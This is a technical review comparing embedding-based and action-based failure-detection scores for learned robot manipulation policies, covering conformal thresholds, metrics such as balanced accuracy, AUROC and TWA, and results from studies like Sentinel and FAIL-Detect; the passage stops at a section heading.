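# Embedding-based and action-based failure scores for robot policies compared, 2024 to 2026

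## What the scores measure and how they are compared

A robot policy is a learned model that turns camera images, the robot's state and sometimes a written instruction into movements. Developers usually train it to imitate recordings of people doing a task, and it can fail in ways nobody listed beforehand, such as closing the gripper next to a cup or freezing halfway to a shelf. Runtime failure detection means noticing such a failure during the attempt. A detector computes a failure score at each step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

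Researchers mainly use two kinds of failure score. An embedding-based score uses the policy's internal features, the vectors it computes from its inputs while producing an action. An action-based score uses the actions the policy outputs. Since 2024, several groups have tested both kinds on the same recorded attempts, and their rankings conflict. The conflict comes partly from differences in robots and tasks, and partly from choices that are easy to overlook, such as whether a score was trained on examples of failure and which metric each group reported.

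### How a policy runs

A manipulation policy runs in a loop. It receives an observation, which includes one or more camera images, the position of the arm and gripper and, for a vision-language-action model (VLA), an instruction in words. A VLA is a large policy built on a vision-language model and can follow instructions across many tasks. The policy turns the observation into an embedding, then uses the embedding to generate an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, then the policy takes a new observation and plans again. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the first observation to success, failure or a step limit.

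When a policy executes only part of each predicted chunk, consecutive chunks contain two plans for the same moments, which a detector can compare. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, used a policy that predicts 16 actions and executes eight before planning again, so the last eight actions of one chunk cover the same period as the first eight of the next. In simulation, Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a VLA that predicts ten actions and executes all ten, leaving no overlap. OpenVLA, an older model, outputs one action at a time, so *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection across many tasks, has no chunk-consistency result for it.

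The loop also limits how often a score can change. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran chunks of eight actions at 20 actions per second, so a new score arrived every 400 milliseconds. Computing the chunk took 54 of those milliseconds, and computing the score took about 0.12.

Operators want the alarm because it leaves time to stop the arm, back up, or call a person. VLAs most need an alarm on unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* reports success rates as high as 80 to 90% on tasks from the training data, but 30 to 60% on new tasks without further training. Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated one possible response on a real arm that was about to miss a mushroom it should have put on a plate. The alarm paused the policy, a correction turned the wrist camera towards the mushroom, and the policy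 resumed and grasped it. They did not measure how often this kind of correction works.

False alarms are also a problem, because each one stops a robot that would have succeeded. Podolinsky and colleagues consider a detector impractical if it interrupts more than 40% of successful rollouts.

### An unfamiliar embedding, or two plans that disagree

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave a green towel to a two-armed robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey ones. The new image should produce an embedding some distance from those of earlier successful rollouts, which would raise a score that measures this distance.

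Some action-based scores compare the overlapping parts of successive action chunks. For example, an arm might be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but if successive chunks alternate between the two, it runs into the obstacle. The score rises at every switch, even though each plan would work if the robot stuck to it. Other action-based scores measure the spread of several chunks generated from one observation or, for policies that output actions as discrete tokens, use the token probabilities.

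In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) built an embedding-based detector and an action-based detector for the same policies. The first measures the distance of the last-layer features from the training data, and the second measures the mismatch between overlapping action chunks. Not all scores fit one of these two kinds. Of the nine scores that Xu and colleagues compared, five take only observations as input, two take only actions, and two take both.

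Agia and colleagues argue that embedding-based scores are not "policy aware". A high score indicates that the scene is unlike the calibration scenes, but not how the policy behaves there, and the policy may still perform well. Action-based scores can miss failures, because a policy can put an object in the wrong place with smooth, consistent plans. Spread between sampled actions is also ambiguous, since a policy trained on varied demonstrations may have several good ways to proceed.

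Studies also differ in the data they use to fit a score, which can matter as much as the choice of family. Xu and colleagues fit theirs only on successes, because failures are expensive to collect, sometimes dangerous, and too varied to list. *SAFE* instead trains a probe, a small classifier, on embeddings from rollouts labeled as successes or failures. The paper argues that a generalist policy constantly meets new tasks, and that a detector fit only on past successes will treat novelty as failure. Its simpler distance scores also use the labels, subtracting the distance to failed rollouts from the distance to successful ones.

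If a trained probe on embeddings outperforms an untrained consistency score on actions, the advantage may come from the embeddings or from the labelled failures used to train the probe, because the two scores differ in both respects.

### Unfamiliar and failing are different things

An out-of-distribution (OOD) rollout is one unlike the data behind the policy or the score. It can still succeed, and a familiar one can fail, which makes four cases. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, ran three simulated tasks both in their ordinary form and with altered objects or targets. Their success rates imply roughly these numbers of rollouts:

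| Task | Familiar success | OOD success | Familiar failure | OOD failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks into boxes | 89 | 171 | 11 | 129 |
| Placing a block on a target | 120 | 216 | 80 | 384 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) | 60 | 44 | 90 | 106 |

A detector that flagged every altered scene and no ordinary ones would still be mediocre at detecting failures on these tasks. On the sorting task, it would catch 92% of the failures but also raise false alarms on 66% of the successes. On PushT, it would catch only 54% of the failures and raise false alarms on 42% of the successes.

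That calculation is a little unfair to embedding-based scores. Even when a rollout starts in an ordinary scene, small errors can accumulate and move the arm into positions that no demonstration contains. An embedding-based score can rise then too. Römer and colleagues point out that the difficult comparison is between an OOD success and a familiar failure. A useful score has to be lower for the success, even though the success looks stranger.

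### From a score to an alarm

Raw scores fluctuate from step to step, so most detectors smooth them before comparing them with anything. Lee and Har average the last five values. Römer and colleagues sum over a sliding window whose length they tune for each method. Agia and colleagues sum all values since the start of the rollout, which brings out small but persistent inconsistency, but the sum also grows with the rollout's length. Seligmann and colleagues heavily smooth their action-based score but leave their embedding-based score unsmoothed because it didn't need smoothing in their tests.

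An alarm at any step marks the whole rollout as a predicted failure. So with a constant threshold, only a rollout's highest score determines whether it is flagged. Researchers track the highest score so far, called the running maximum.

The usual way to set the threshold is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a calibration set of successful rollouts. Lee and Har give the simplest version. Take the highest score of each of N calibration successes, sort these N numbers, choose a tolerated false-alarm rate α, and set the threshold at the k-th smallest, where

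k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 successes and α = 0.05, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest of the fifty maxima. Small calibration sets restrict what this can promise. Ten successes cannot support a bound tighter than one in eleven, about 9%, and ten is what Römer and colleagues had for each of their two real-robot tasks.

If scores normally run low at the start of a task and high in the middle, a constant threshold set high enough for the middle is too high for the start. Xu and colleagues therefore use a threshold that varies with time. Römer and colleagues describe a version that splits the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. The first group is used to compute the average score at each step. For each rollout in the second group, the method finds the largest scaled deviation from that average at any step, and a high quantile of those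 deviations becomes the margin. The threshold at each step is the average plus the scaled margin. *FailureSpot* (2026), a more recent VLA study, computes this type of threshold from held-out successful rollouts on seen tasks, meaning the tasks that also supplied rollouts for fitting the score.

A cruder option is to take a separate quantile at every step. This loses the guarantee, because each step has its own chance of a false alarm and a rollout has dozens of steps.

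Using a time-varying threshold means treating step 30 of one rollout as comparable with step 30 of another. Seligmann and colleagues keep the threshold constant because some of their real tasks vary a lot in length. Lee and Har do the same because an unfamiliar scene can change how fast the robot works.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

The guarantee is that if a new successful rollout comes from the same distribution as the calibration successes, the probability that it triggers a false alarm at any step is at most α. This does not limit how many failures the score misses, because a score that never changed would satisfy the bound and detect no failures.

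The condition that new successes resemble those used for calibration also fails when operators most want help. *SAFE* calibrated on seen tasks and tested on unseen ones, which supplied no rollouts for fitting. For its own probes, the share of successes left unflagged stayed near the target level on two of five combinations of policy and test bed and fell below it on the other three.

Bounding the share of missed failures requires labelled failures. Podolinsky and colleagues use Learn-then-Test, in which the operator sets a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch in time. The procedure checks candidate thresholds against labelled successes and failures, keeps those that meet both targets with 90% confidence, and returns nothing if none does. In tests on 14 train-and-test splits, it returned no threshold for four to seven of them, depending on the target. When it did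 return one, both targets were always met on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target was met in 40 to 86% of cases and the detection target in 57 to 90%.

An ordinary conformal threshold on the maximum score met its false-alarm target in 57 to 71% of the runs on seen tasks and in at most 21% on unseen ones. It can miss the target even on seen tasks because the conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and one particular set can produce a threshold that is too low. A small test set also adds noise. The comparison somewhat favors Learn-then-Test, since its percentages leave out the runs on which it abstained. Podolinsky and colleagues treat the percentages as trends because there were only 14 runs.

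Bounds on both missed failures and false alarms make it possible to estimate how often an alarm is real, which a bound on false alarms alone does not. If 20% of rollouts fail, and the detector catches 80% of failures while flagging 10% of successes, then it flags 24% of all rollouts. Two-thirds of those (16% of all rollouts) are real failures.

### The metrics, on eight rollouts

Four metrics recur across the studies.

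- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of two shares: the failures that the detector flags, and the successes that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The imaginary detector of altered scenes would get about 0.63 on sorting, 0.59 on block placing and 0.56 on PushT.
- **AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, usually with the maximum over the rollout as its score. It needs no threshold, and 0.5 is again guessing.
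- **Detection time** is the step of the first alarm on a failed rollout, as a fraction of the maximum length. Lower is earlier.
- **Timestep-wise accuracy (TWA)**, which Römer and colleagues introduced, is balanced accuracy with a discount for lateness. A failure caught at detection time d earns 1 − d instead of 1.

Suppose a task has a cap of 41 steps, numbered 0 to 40. Four rollouts succeed, after 10, 12, 15 and 20 steps, and four fail and run to the cap. A detector flags one success and three failures, the failures at steps 8, 20 and 32.

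The detector flagged three of the four failures and one of the four successes, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. The three detection times are 8/40, 20/40 and 32/40, or 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5. For TWA, the detected failures score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the missed one scores 0. These sum to 1.5, which divided by four failures is 0.375. Averaging this with 0.75 gives a TWA of 0.5625.

AUROC is the fraction of failure-success pairs in which the failure has the higher score, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose four failures have peak scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.45, and four successes have peak scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The failure has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81.

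TWA has a narrower range than it appears to have. Some trivial detectors on the same eight rollouts show why:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Mean detection time | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.5625 |
| Flags every rollout at step 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Never raises an alarm | 0.50 | none | 0.50 |
| Flags every failure at step 40 and no success | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

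A detector that never raises an alarm gets a TWA of 0.5, and one that classifies every episode correctly but only at the final step scores no higher. Small differences above 0.5 therefore deserve more attention than the same differences in balanced accuracy. The second row shows why detection time means little by itself. Römer and colleagues, and later Lee and Har, put detection time in parentheses when a detector flags fewer than 40% of failures or correctly leaves fewer than 40% of successes unflagged.

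Studies also define average detection time differently. Römer and colleagues average over caught failures only. *SAFE* averages over all failures and counts a missed one as 1, which would turn the 0.5 in the example into 0.625. This difference alone can make the same detector look slower in one paper than in another. Elapsed time can also confound all of these figures, because successful runs often end early while failed runs continue to the cap.

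None of the four metrics compares the time of the alarm with the moment when things went wrong. An alarm at half the maximum length might come well before the gripper misses the cup, or long after. Agia and colleagues define failure as not completing the task within the time limit, so nobody has to mark that moment. Podolinsky and colleagues use an AI model to label the point in each video where the mistake becomes apparent or a person would step in, and they count a failure as caught early only if the alarm comes no later than that. This is closer to what an operator cares about, though the labels involve some judgement. *SAFE* reports that some such moments were hard to place when marking them by hand, because a frozen arm may recover and a gripper that keeps missing has no obvious point at which failure becomes certain.

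### The test beds

Most of the comparisons use simulators, where hundreds of failures cost nothing. Five names come up repeatedly.

- **Robomimic** is a set of simulated manipulation tasks; Xu and colleagues used four of them, including putting a square on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms.
- **PushT** is a flat task in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and Agia and colleagues count a success when the overlap passes 90% within 300 steps.
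- **LIBERO** is a family of simulated tasks with written instructions; its LIBERO-10 suite has ten long tasks, and the LIBERO-PRO variant moves objects, changes their appearance or alters the surroundings.
- **SimplerEnv** consists of simulated copies of scenes from real-robot data sets, so that policies trained on real recordings can run in it without retraining.
- **RoboCasa** simulates everyday tasks in household kitchens.

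## Action consistency and two kinds of failure, 2024

The 2024 study by Agia and colleagues is the earliest of these comparisons, and it bases the choice of score on the kind of failure. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan, such as an arm alternating between two ways around an obstacle. In a progress failure, the policy acts smoothly and consistently but doesn't advance the task. For example, it may stall or put an object in the wrong place.

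The Sentinel monitor runs one detector for each kind of failure. An action-based score called STAC (statistical temporal action consistency) detects erratic failures. A vision-language model, which answers questions about video, detects progress failures. The study uses embedding-based scores only as baselines.

All the policies are diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into an action chunk over 100 steps. The same observation can therefore produce a different chunk each time.

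### How STAC computes its score

At each planning step, STAC samples a batch of action chunks from the policy, 256 on tasks with many valid plans and 32 on the others. Successive chunks overlap by eight actions on PushT and by twelve on the other tasks, where the robot executes only four of the sixteen predicted actions before planning again. STAC trims the old and new batches to this overlap, drops the open-or-close gripper commands, and measures how far apart the two batches are.

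One such measure is the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a similarity between two plans x and y,

s(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β),

which is 1 for identical plans and falls towards 0 as they diverge, at a rate set by β. The distance between the batches is then

D = (mean s within the old batch) + (mean s within the new batch) − 2 × (mean s between the batches).

Suppose β is 1 and a plan is a single number, −1 for passing an obstacle on the left and +1 for passing it on the right. The similarity of a left plan and a right plan is then about 0.02.

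| Old batch | New batch | D |
|---|---|---|
| All left | All right | 1.96 |
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.49 |

The second row shows why the score compares whole distributions. It doesn't penalize a policy for having two good options, whereas a score based on the variance of the sampled actions would be highest in that case. Agia and colleagues also tried two versions based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, and found that they performed similarly.

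STAC adds up these distances from the start of the rollout. After j comparisons the score is

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ,

and the alarm goes off when η exceeds the 95th percentile of the final sums from successful rollouts, 50 for each simulated task and ten for the real one. Because a distance is never negative, the sum never falls, so a rollout that crosses the threshold at any step also ends above it. A conformal bound on the final sum therefore covers every step.

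Agia and colleagues manually removed simulated successes with unacceptable behavior, such as jitter, from the calibration set, so the false-alarm guarantee covers only successes that would pass the same filter. Ten rollouts are also too few to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate on the real task.

The hypothesis for why inconsistency predicts failure is that a chunk contains an implicit forecast of what will happen while the robot executes it. In a familiar scene the forecast is about right and the next plan continues the last one, but in an unfamiliar scene the forecast is wrong and the policy has to revise its plan. The robot must execute enough actions between plans for the error to show. On PushT, STAC detected 95% of failures when the robot executed eight actions before planning again, 78% with four, and 61% with two.

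### Confident mistakes and the video monitor

If the policy keeps following a wrong plan, consecutive batches agree and D stays near zero. No threshold on D reliably detects this failure, because a failed rollout can be as consistent as a successful one. Detecting it requires some knowledge of the robot's goal, which neither the sampled actions nor the calibration scores contain.

Sentinel gets that knowledge from a written task description, which it sends to a vision-language model along with the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. Sentinel prompts the model to write questions about the motion of the robot and the objects, answer them, assess progress, and finish with "ok" or "failure". In the experiments, Sentinel queried the model twice per rollout.

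An alarm from either detector stops the robot. Agia and colleagues chose this rule partly because they had no failure data for weighting the two detectors, and partly because the detectors run at different speeds. The drawback is that false alarms from the two detectors can add up.

Speed is a bigger problem than the paper suggests. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, took 14 seconds on average to reply, and the simulated tasks other than PushT have time limits of 13 and 24 seconds. The reported detection times evidently exclude this delay, since some GPT-4o alarms are listed at 5.6 seconds. Agia and colleagues argue that progress failures don't need urgent intervention. That is reasonable when an arm has stalled, but less so when it is about to put something down in the wrong place.

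### Where embedding distance kept up, and where it failed

The embedding baselines measure the Mahalanobis distance between the current features z and those from successful rollouts,

√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the successful features and Σ their covariance, so that a deviation counts for more in directions where successes vary little. One version uses the policy's own encoder. The other two use CLIP and ResNet, general image models that play no part in choosing the actions. All three sum their distances over the rollout, as STAC does.

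On PushT, the test changes the size and proportions of the T-shaped block. STAC was the only score with a balanced accuracy above 90%, but embedding distance also did well. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) re-scored the released rollouts, which cover ten settings, each with 7 to 21 successes and 15 to 36 failures. Embedding distance reached 0.93 to 1.0 in the six settings that include it, while STAC ranged from 0.57 to 1.0 across its variants. The two ranges don't cover identical settings, so they don't show which score is better, but they also don't support a clear lead for STAC.

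The Close Box task shows a much clearer difference between the two families of scores. Two mobile arms have to fold three lids within 24 seconds, and the test changes the size of the box. The policy succeeded in 91% of ordinary rollouts and 41% of rollouts with resized boxes, so there were many unfamiliar successes that a novelty score could wrongly flag as failures. Each cell below gives the share of failures caught, then the share of successes left unflagged.

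| Score | Ordinary boxes | Resized boxes |
|---|---|---|
| STAC, maximum mean discrepancy | 100% / 94% | 99% / 93% |
| Embedding distance, policy encoder | 25% / 98% | 100% / 0% |
| Embedding distance, CLIP | 100% / 95% | 100% / 0% |
| Embedding distance, ResNet | 100% / 95% | 100% / 0% |
| Variance of sampled actions | 33% / 94% | 28% / 100% |
| Denoising loss | 100% / 90% | 100% / 94% |

On ordinary boxes, CLIP and ResNet matched STAC in accuracy, but their alarms came eight to eleven seconds later. On resized boxes, all three embedding scores flagged every rollout, including the successful ones. This is the study's clearest evidence that a score can detect an unfamiliar scene perfectly without distinguishing failures from successes.

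Some of that collapse may come from the summing. A Mahalanobis distance is well above zero even in a familiar scene, so its sum climbs steadily with time, and a success that takes longer than usual can cross the threshold. Summing can't explain all of it, because the policy-encoder score raised its alarms after 1.6 seconds on average, but the study doesn't test any embedding score without the sum. It also gives the policies point clouds instead of camera images to make changes in size and position more salient, which probably makes the policy encoder more sensitive to harmless changes too.

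The last two rows of the table are both action-based, but they differ enormously. The variance score has sometimes caused confusion. It is probably the "diffusion-ensemble baseline" that Li and colleagues list among the released scores, but it isn't an ensemble in the usual sense. It measures the spread of chunks from one policy, because training and running several would have taken too much compute. The denoising loss adds noise to the sampled actions and measures how well the policy predicts that noise. It came close to STAC on Close Box without comparing successive plans, so that result is stronger evidence for using the policy's outputs in general than for using temporal consistency in particular. On PushT, where the policy has more valid plans, STAC did better.

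### The combined monitor

In Cover Object, two arms must lay a cloth over a box within 13 seconds, and the test places the box outside the range of positions in the demonstrations. The policy typically releases the cloth too early, in one smooth motion. A second Close Box test uses changes that mostly cause progress failures. In the real-world Push Chair task, a mobile arm must tuck a chair under a table from unfamiliar starting positions, and the arm tends to fail when the chair rotates away. Each table cell lists failures caught, then false alarms on successful runs.

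| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mostly erratic failures | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Close Box, mostly progress failures | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Cover Object, progress failures | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Push Chair, real robot | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

STAC missed almost nine in ten failures on Cover Object, which confirms the predicted blind spot. Among the simulated tests, Sentinel improved most on its better detector in the second Close Box test, where each detector caught failures that the other missed. In the other two simulated tests, adding the weaker detector raised the detection rate by one to three percentage points and the false alarm rate by four to seven. It did make alarms earlier on Cover Object with the box moved, where Sentinel's came at 8.7 seconds on average, compared with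 12 for the vision-language model alone.

Push Chair consists of ten successes and ten failures, so a single rollout changes the detection rate or the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points. STAC detected eight of the ten failures, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 44 to 97%. Sampled-action variance detected six, and each score had one false alarm. A difference of two rollouts is too small to rank the scores.

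The results for Cover Object, Push Chair and the second Close Box test include no embedding-based score. This is a serious gap for comparing the two families, particularly on Cover Object, where the policy succeeded in 98% of ordinary rollouts and 3% of those with a moved box. At these rates, a detector that flagged every moved box and nothing else would catch roughly 97% of the failures, with false alarms on about 2% of the successes. It would beat Sentinel without using any information about task progress. A real embedding score might miss some moved boxes, but novelty and failure nearly coincide in this test, unlike in the first Close Box test, where the boxes were resized.

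### Hard cases for the two-way split

Agia and colleagues assign failure types to whole test sets, based on the type of failure each change mostly causes, rather than to individual rollouts. The types also overlap. STAC caught 65% of the failures in the Close Box test meant for progress failures. On PushT, the policy tends to settle with the block over the target in the wrong orientation, which sounds like a progress failure, yet STAC caught nearly all of the failures. Perhaps the policy keeps switching between actions once it is stuck. Or STAC's cumulative score may keep growing because failures run to the step limit. Römer and colleagues, who reused the PushT data, found that cumulative scores detect failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer.

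A policy with several valid plans poses a different problem, because the distance can rise when the policy correctly commits to one of them. In the obstacle example, going from undecided to all left produced a distance of 0.49. Römer and colleagues make this objection to STAC, which did no better than guessing on their block-sorting task. Calibration helps somewhat, since successful rollouts also include such choices and raise the threshold. It helps less if a new scene requires more choices than the calibration scenes did.

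STAC can also make the opposite error. If the policy stays evenly split between left and right, the distributions match and D is zero. But the robot executes only one sampled chunk at a time, so it may draw left, then right, then left. The first movement would usually make the policy favour one side, but if it doesn't, the robot can behave erratically while STAC's score indicates perfect consistency.

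If a robot smoothly grasps the wrong object, STAC should miss the failure, and so should an embedding score if both objects are familiar. Under the two-way split this is a progress failure, so the vision-language model must detect it, which requires a task description precise enough to tell the objects apart. The model is also prompted to raise an alarm only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time, so it may not flag an early mistake while there is still time to correct it. None of the four tasks tests this case.

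Agia and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their two categories may not be exhaustive, and Agia repeats the point as the first limitation of the method in a 2026 doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. The categories cover every failure by definition, because the study defines each as the complement of the other, but the detectors do not. For example, a robot can carry a cup steadily to the right shelf, with consistent plans and good progress, and drop it in the last second.

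## Density and novelty scores on single-task policies, early 2025

The embedding baselines in the Sentinel study were distances added up over time. In early 2025, Xu and colleagues tested whether a network trained on familiar data gives a better score. They compared nine scores, none of which requires recorded failures. Six, which they call "learned", use such a network. The other three, which they call "post-hoc", are computed directly from the policy's features or actions. One of these is STAC, the 2024 score that compares overlapping action chunks.

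The paper introducing the FAIL-Detect framework concludes that learned scores beat post-hoc ones, and that its own density score, logpZO, is the most consistent of the nine scores compared.

Each policy in the study learned a single task from demonstrations, either by diffusion or by flow matching, a related method that also turns random noise into actions. An "observation" combines image features from the policy's encoder with the robot's own state, such as the gripper position, so the observation-based scores are not purely visual.

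### How logpZO works

logpZO uses a flow model, a network that learns to move points from one distribution to another. Training uses the same demonstrations as the policy:

1. Take an observation O from the demonstrations and draw a vector Z of standard Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions.
2. Pick a point on the straight line between them, O[s] = O + s(Z − O), with s between 0 and 1.
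3. Train the network f to output the direction of the line, so that f(O[s], s) ≈ Z − O.

At runtime, the detector takes one full step from the new observation towards the noise and squares the length of the result:

score = ‖O + f(O, 0)‖².

Under a Gaussian distribution, longer vectors have lower density, so a high score should indicate an unusual observation.

When observations and noise vectors are paired at random, as is usual, a single step of a perfectly trained network would send every familiar observation to the origin. At s = 0 the network receives O but no information about the noise vector paired with it, so its best possible output is the average of Z − O, which is −O because the noise averages to zero. The score is therefore the squared error of a network that should output −O. Xu and colleagues' explanation that a familiar observation should land close to a sample of the noise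 isn't quite right for a single step.

Suppose each observation is a single number and the demonstrations lie near 2. The network learns to output about −2 there, which gives a score near 0. At 5, where it had no training data, it might output −3, giving a score of (5 − 3)² = 4. So logpZO behaves more like a prediction error than a density, and is more similar to random network distillation, described below, than its name suggests.

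A flow that took many small steps would place familiar observations about √d from the origin in d dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) points out that unfamiliar inputs can land at that distance too, because a vector's length carries no information about its direction. The single-step flow sends familiar observations to zero instead, but an unfamiliar observation also ends up there if the network happens to extrapolate well.

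### The log-likelihood variant

A second score, logpO, uses the same kind of flow to estimate the likelihood of the observation itself. This takes an extra term:

log p(O) = log p(Z) + log |det ∂Z/∂O|,

where the last part measures how much the flow stretches or compresses space around O. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) takes a similar approach to ordinary images, estimating the likelihood of their encoder features with a diffusion model.

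Likelihood has worked poorly as a novelty score on raw images. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes a flow trained on pictures of clothing that assigns higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. The paper attributes this to the flow learning how neighboring pixels relate rather than what the picture shows, and those pixel relationships are much the same in any picture. Flows trained on high-level features did better in the paper's tests, which supports fitting logpO and logpZO on encoder features.

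### Random network distillation, a mixed case

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND) to reward game-playing agents for reaching states they had rarely visited. A target network has random weights that never change, and a predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the training data. The score is the squared difference between the two outputs, which should be larger on inputs unlike the training data.

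Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and found that the error on a digit fell as the number of training examples of it grew. They also considered the concern that a good enough predictor would match the target everywhere and detect nothing, but standard gradient training did not generalize that far in their test. The same concern applies to the single-step logpZO, perhaps more strongly, because −O is much simpler to learn than a random network.

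Xu and colleagues give RND both the observation and the action chunk, so a high score can come from an unfamiliar scene, an unfamiliar action, or a familiar action at the wrong moment. Using both inputs may make RND a better detector, but it also means that RND's results can't show whether embedding-based or action-based scores work better. The study doesn't test RND on observations alone or on actions alone, which would have shown which input mattered.

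### Cluster distance and smoothness

PCA-kmeans measures how far an observation is from the demonstrations. It first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the training features vary most. It then groups the reduced features into 64 clusters and scores a new observation by its distance to the nearest cluster center. Because PCA discards the directions in which the demonstrations barely vary, the score can miss an anomaly that appears only in those directions. The Mahalanobis distance in the Sentinel study gives most weight to those directions.

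The method comes from a larger system for supervising fleets of robots, described by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*. That system computed the distance on predicted future images, adjusted its threshold according to how often people had to intervene, and ran it alongside a classifier trained on the moments before those interventions. Xu and colleagues kept only the distance, computed on the current observation, because they assumed no failure data was available. Their results for the method are therefore weak evidence of how well the full system performs.

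SPARC, or spectral arc length, takes only actions. Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues (2015), in *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, designed it to assess human movement, for example in people recovering from a stroke. It uses the frequency spectrum of the movement's speed, V̂(ω), scaled to equal 1 at zero frequency:

SPARC = −∫ √((1/ω_c)² + (dV̂/dω)²) dω, from 0 to a cutoff frequency ω_c.

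The integral is the length of the spectrum's curve. Stopping and starting adds bumps that lengthen the curve, so less smooth movements have more negative values. Using the value as a failure score therefore requires flipping its sign.

Balasubramanian and colleagues warn that smoothness depends strongly on the task. For example, a healthy person slows down sharply when a reach has to pass through an intermediate point, and a robot may have to pause before a grasp. Comparing rollouts of the same task at the same step reduces this problem.

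The remaining three scores are all learned. CFM uses another type of flow model, while DER and NatPN train a network to estimate its own uncertainty. CFM and one of the other two take only observations as input.

| Score | Input | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observations | The flow's step ends far from zero |
| logpO | Observations | The observation has low estimated likelihood |
| PCA-kmeans | Observations | The nearest cluster of training features is far away |
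| RND | Observations and actions | The predictor fails to match the random network |
| STAC | Actions | Successive plans disagree |
| SPARC | Actions | The movement is jerky |

### The simulated tests

The four simulated tasks come from Robomimic. In Square, the arm puts a square nut on a rod. In Transport, two arms move a hammer between shelves. Can requires dropping a drink can into a small bin. Toolhang, which takes the most dexterity, requires assembling a frame. For the unfamiliar condition, Xu and colleagues simulated someone bumping the third-person camera by raising it 10 cm during the rollout, after step 50 on most tasks and step 15 on Can.

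The flow-matching policy ran 1,000 times per task in ordinary conditions and 2,000 times with the bump. The diffusion policy was slower, so it ran 125 and 250 times. The bump lowered the flow policy's success rate from 85% to 63% on Transport, from 98% to 84% on Can and from 77% to 53% on Toolhang. All thresholds came from successful runs in ordinary conditions, between 747 and 989 per task for the flow policy, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

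Four tasks, two conditions and two accuracy metrics make 16 comparisons for the flow policy.

| Score | In the top three | First place |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 of 16 | 9 or 10 |
| RND | 10 of 16 | 2 |
| STAC | 9 of 16 | 4 |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 of 16 | 0 |

The figure caption lists nine first places for logpZO, while the main text lists ten. The discrepancy doesn't change the ranking. Results with the diffusion policy were similar, and RND and logpZO were again the best two.

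The counts support these two learned scores more strongly than learned scores in general. Ignoring ties, the 16 comparisons have 48 top-three places. The four scores in the table take 33 of them, leaving 15 for the other five scores. Four of those five are learned, and they average fewer than four places each, while STAC has nine. It is fairer to say that two learned scores beat STAC, and that STAC beat the rest on average.

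Xu and colleagues also report an average best balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation. This average uses the best score in each setting, picked after the results were known, so an operator who had to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

### A metric that favors alarms

Half of the 16 comparisons use balanced accuracy. The other half use what Xu and colleagues call weighted accuracy:

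β × (share of failures flagged) + (1 − β) × (share of successes left unflagged),

where β is the fraction of rollouts that succeed. They describe it as reflecting the true mix of successes and failures, but the weights are the wrong way round for that. On the ordinary Can task, where 98% of rollouts succeed, the share of failures flagged gets 98% of the weight. A detector that flagged every rollout would score 0.98, and one that never raised an alarm would score 0.02.

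The published numbers fit the formula as printed, so it isn't just a misprint. On ordinary Can, RND's weighted accuracy is 0.80 at a target false-alarm rate of 1% and reaches 1.00 at about 9%. If successes dominated the metric, it would start near 0.99 and then fall.

Xu and colleagues note that logpZO does especially well on weighted accuracy, while RND does well on balanced accuracy. Because the policies usually succeed, weighted accuracy favors detectors that raise alarms readily, which may explain part of logpZO's lead.

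The weighted figures also show how much the results vary by task. On ordinary Toolhang, RND scored 0.38 with a target of flagging about 5% of successes. If it met that target, it caught only about 21% of failures. With the bumped camera, it scored 0.51, which is within the 0.47 to 0.53 range expected from guessing.

### STAC with a moving threshold

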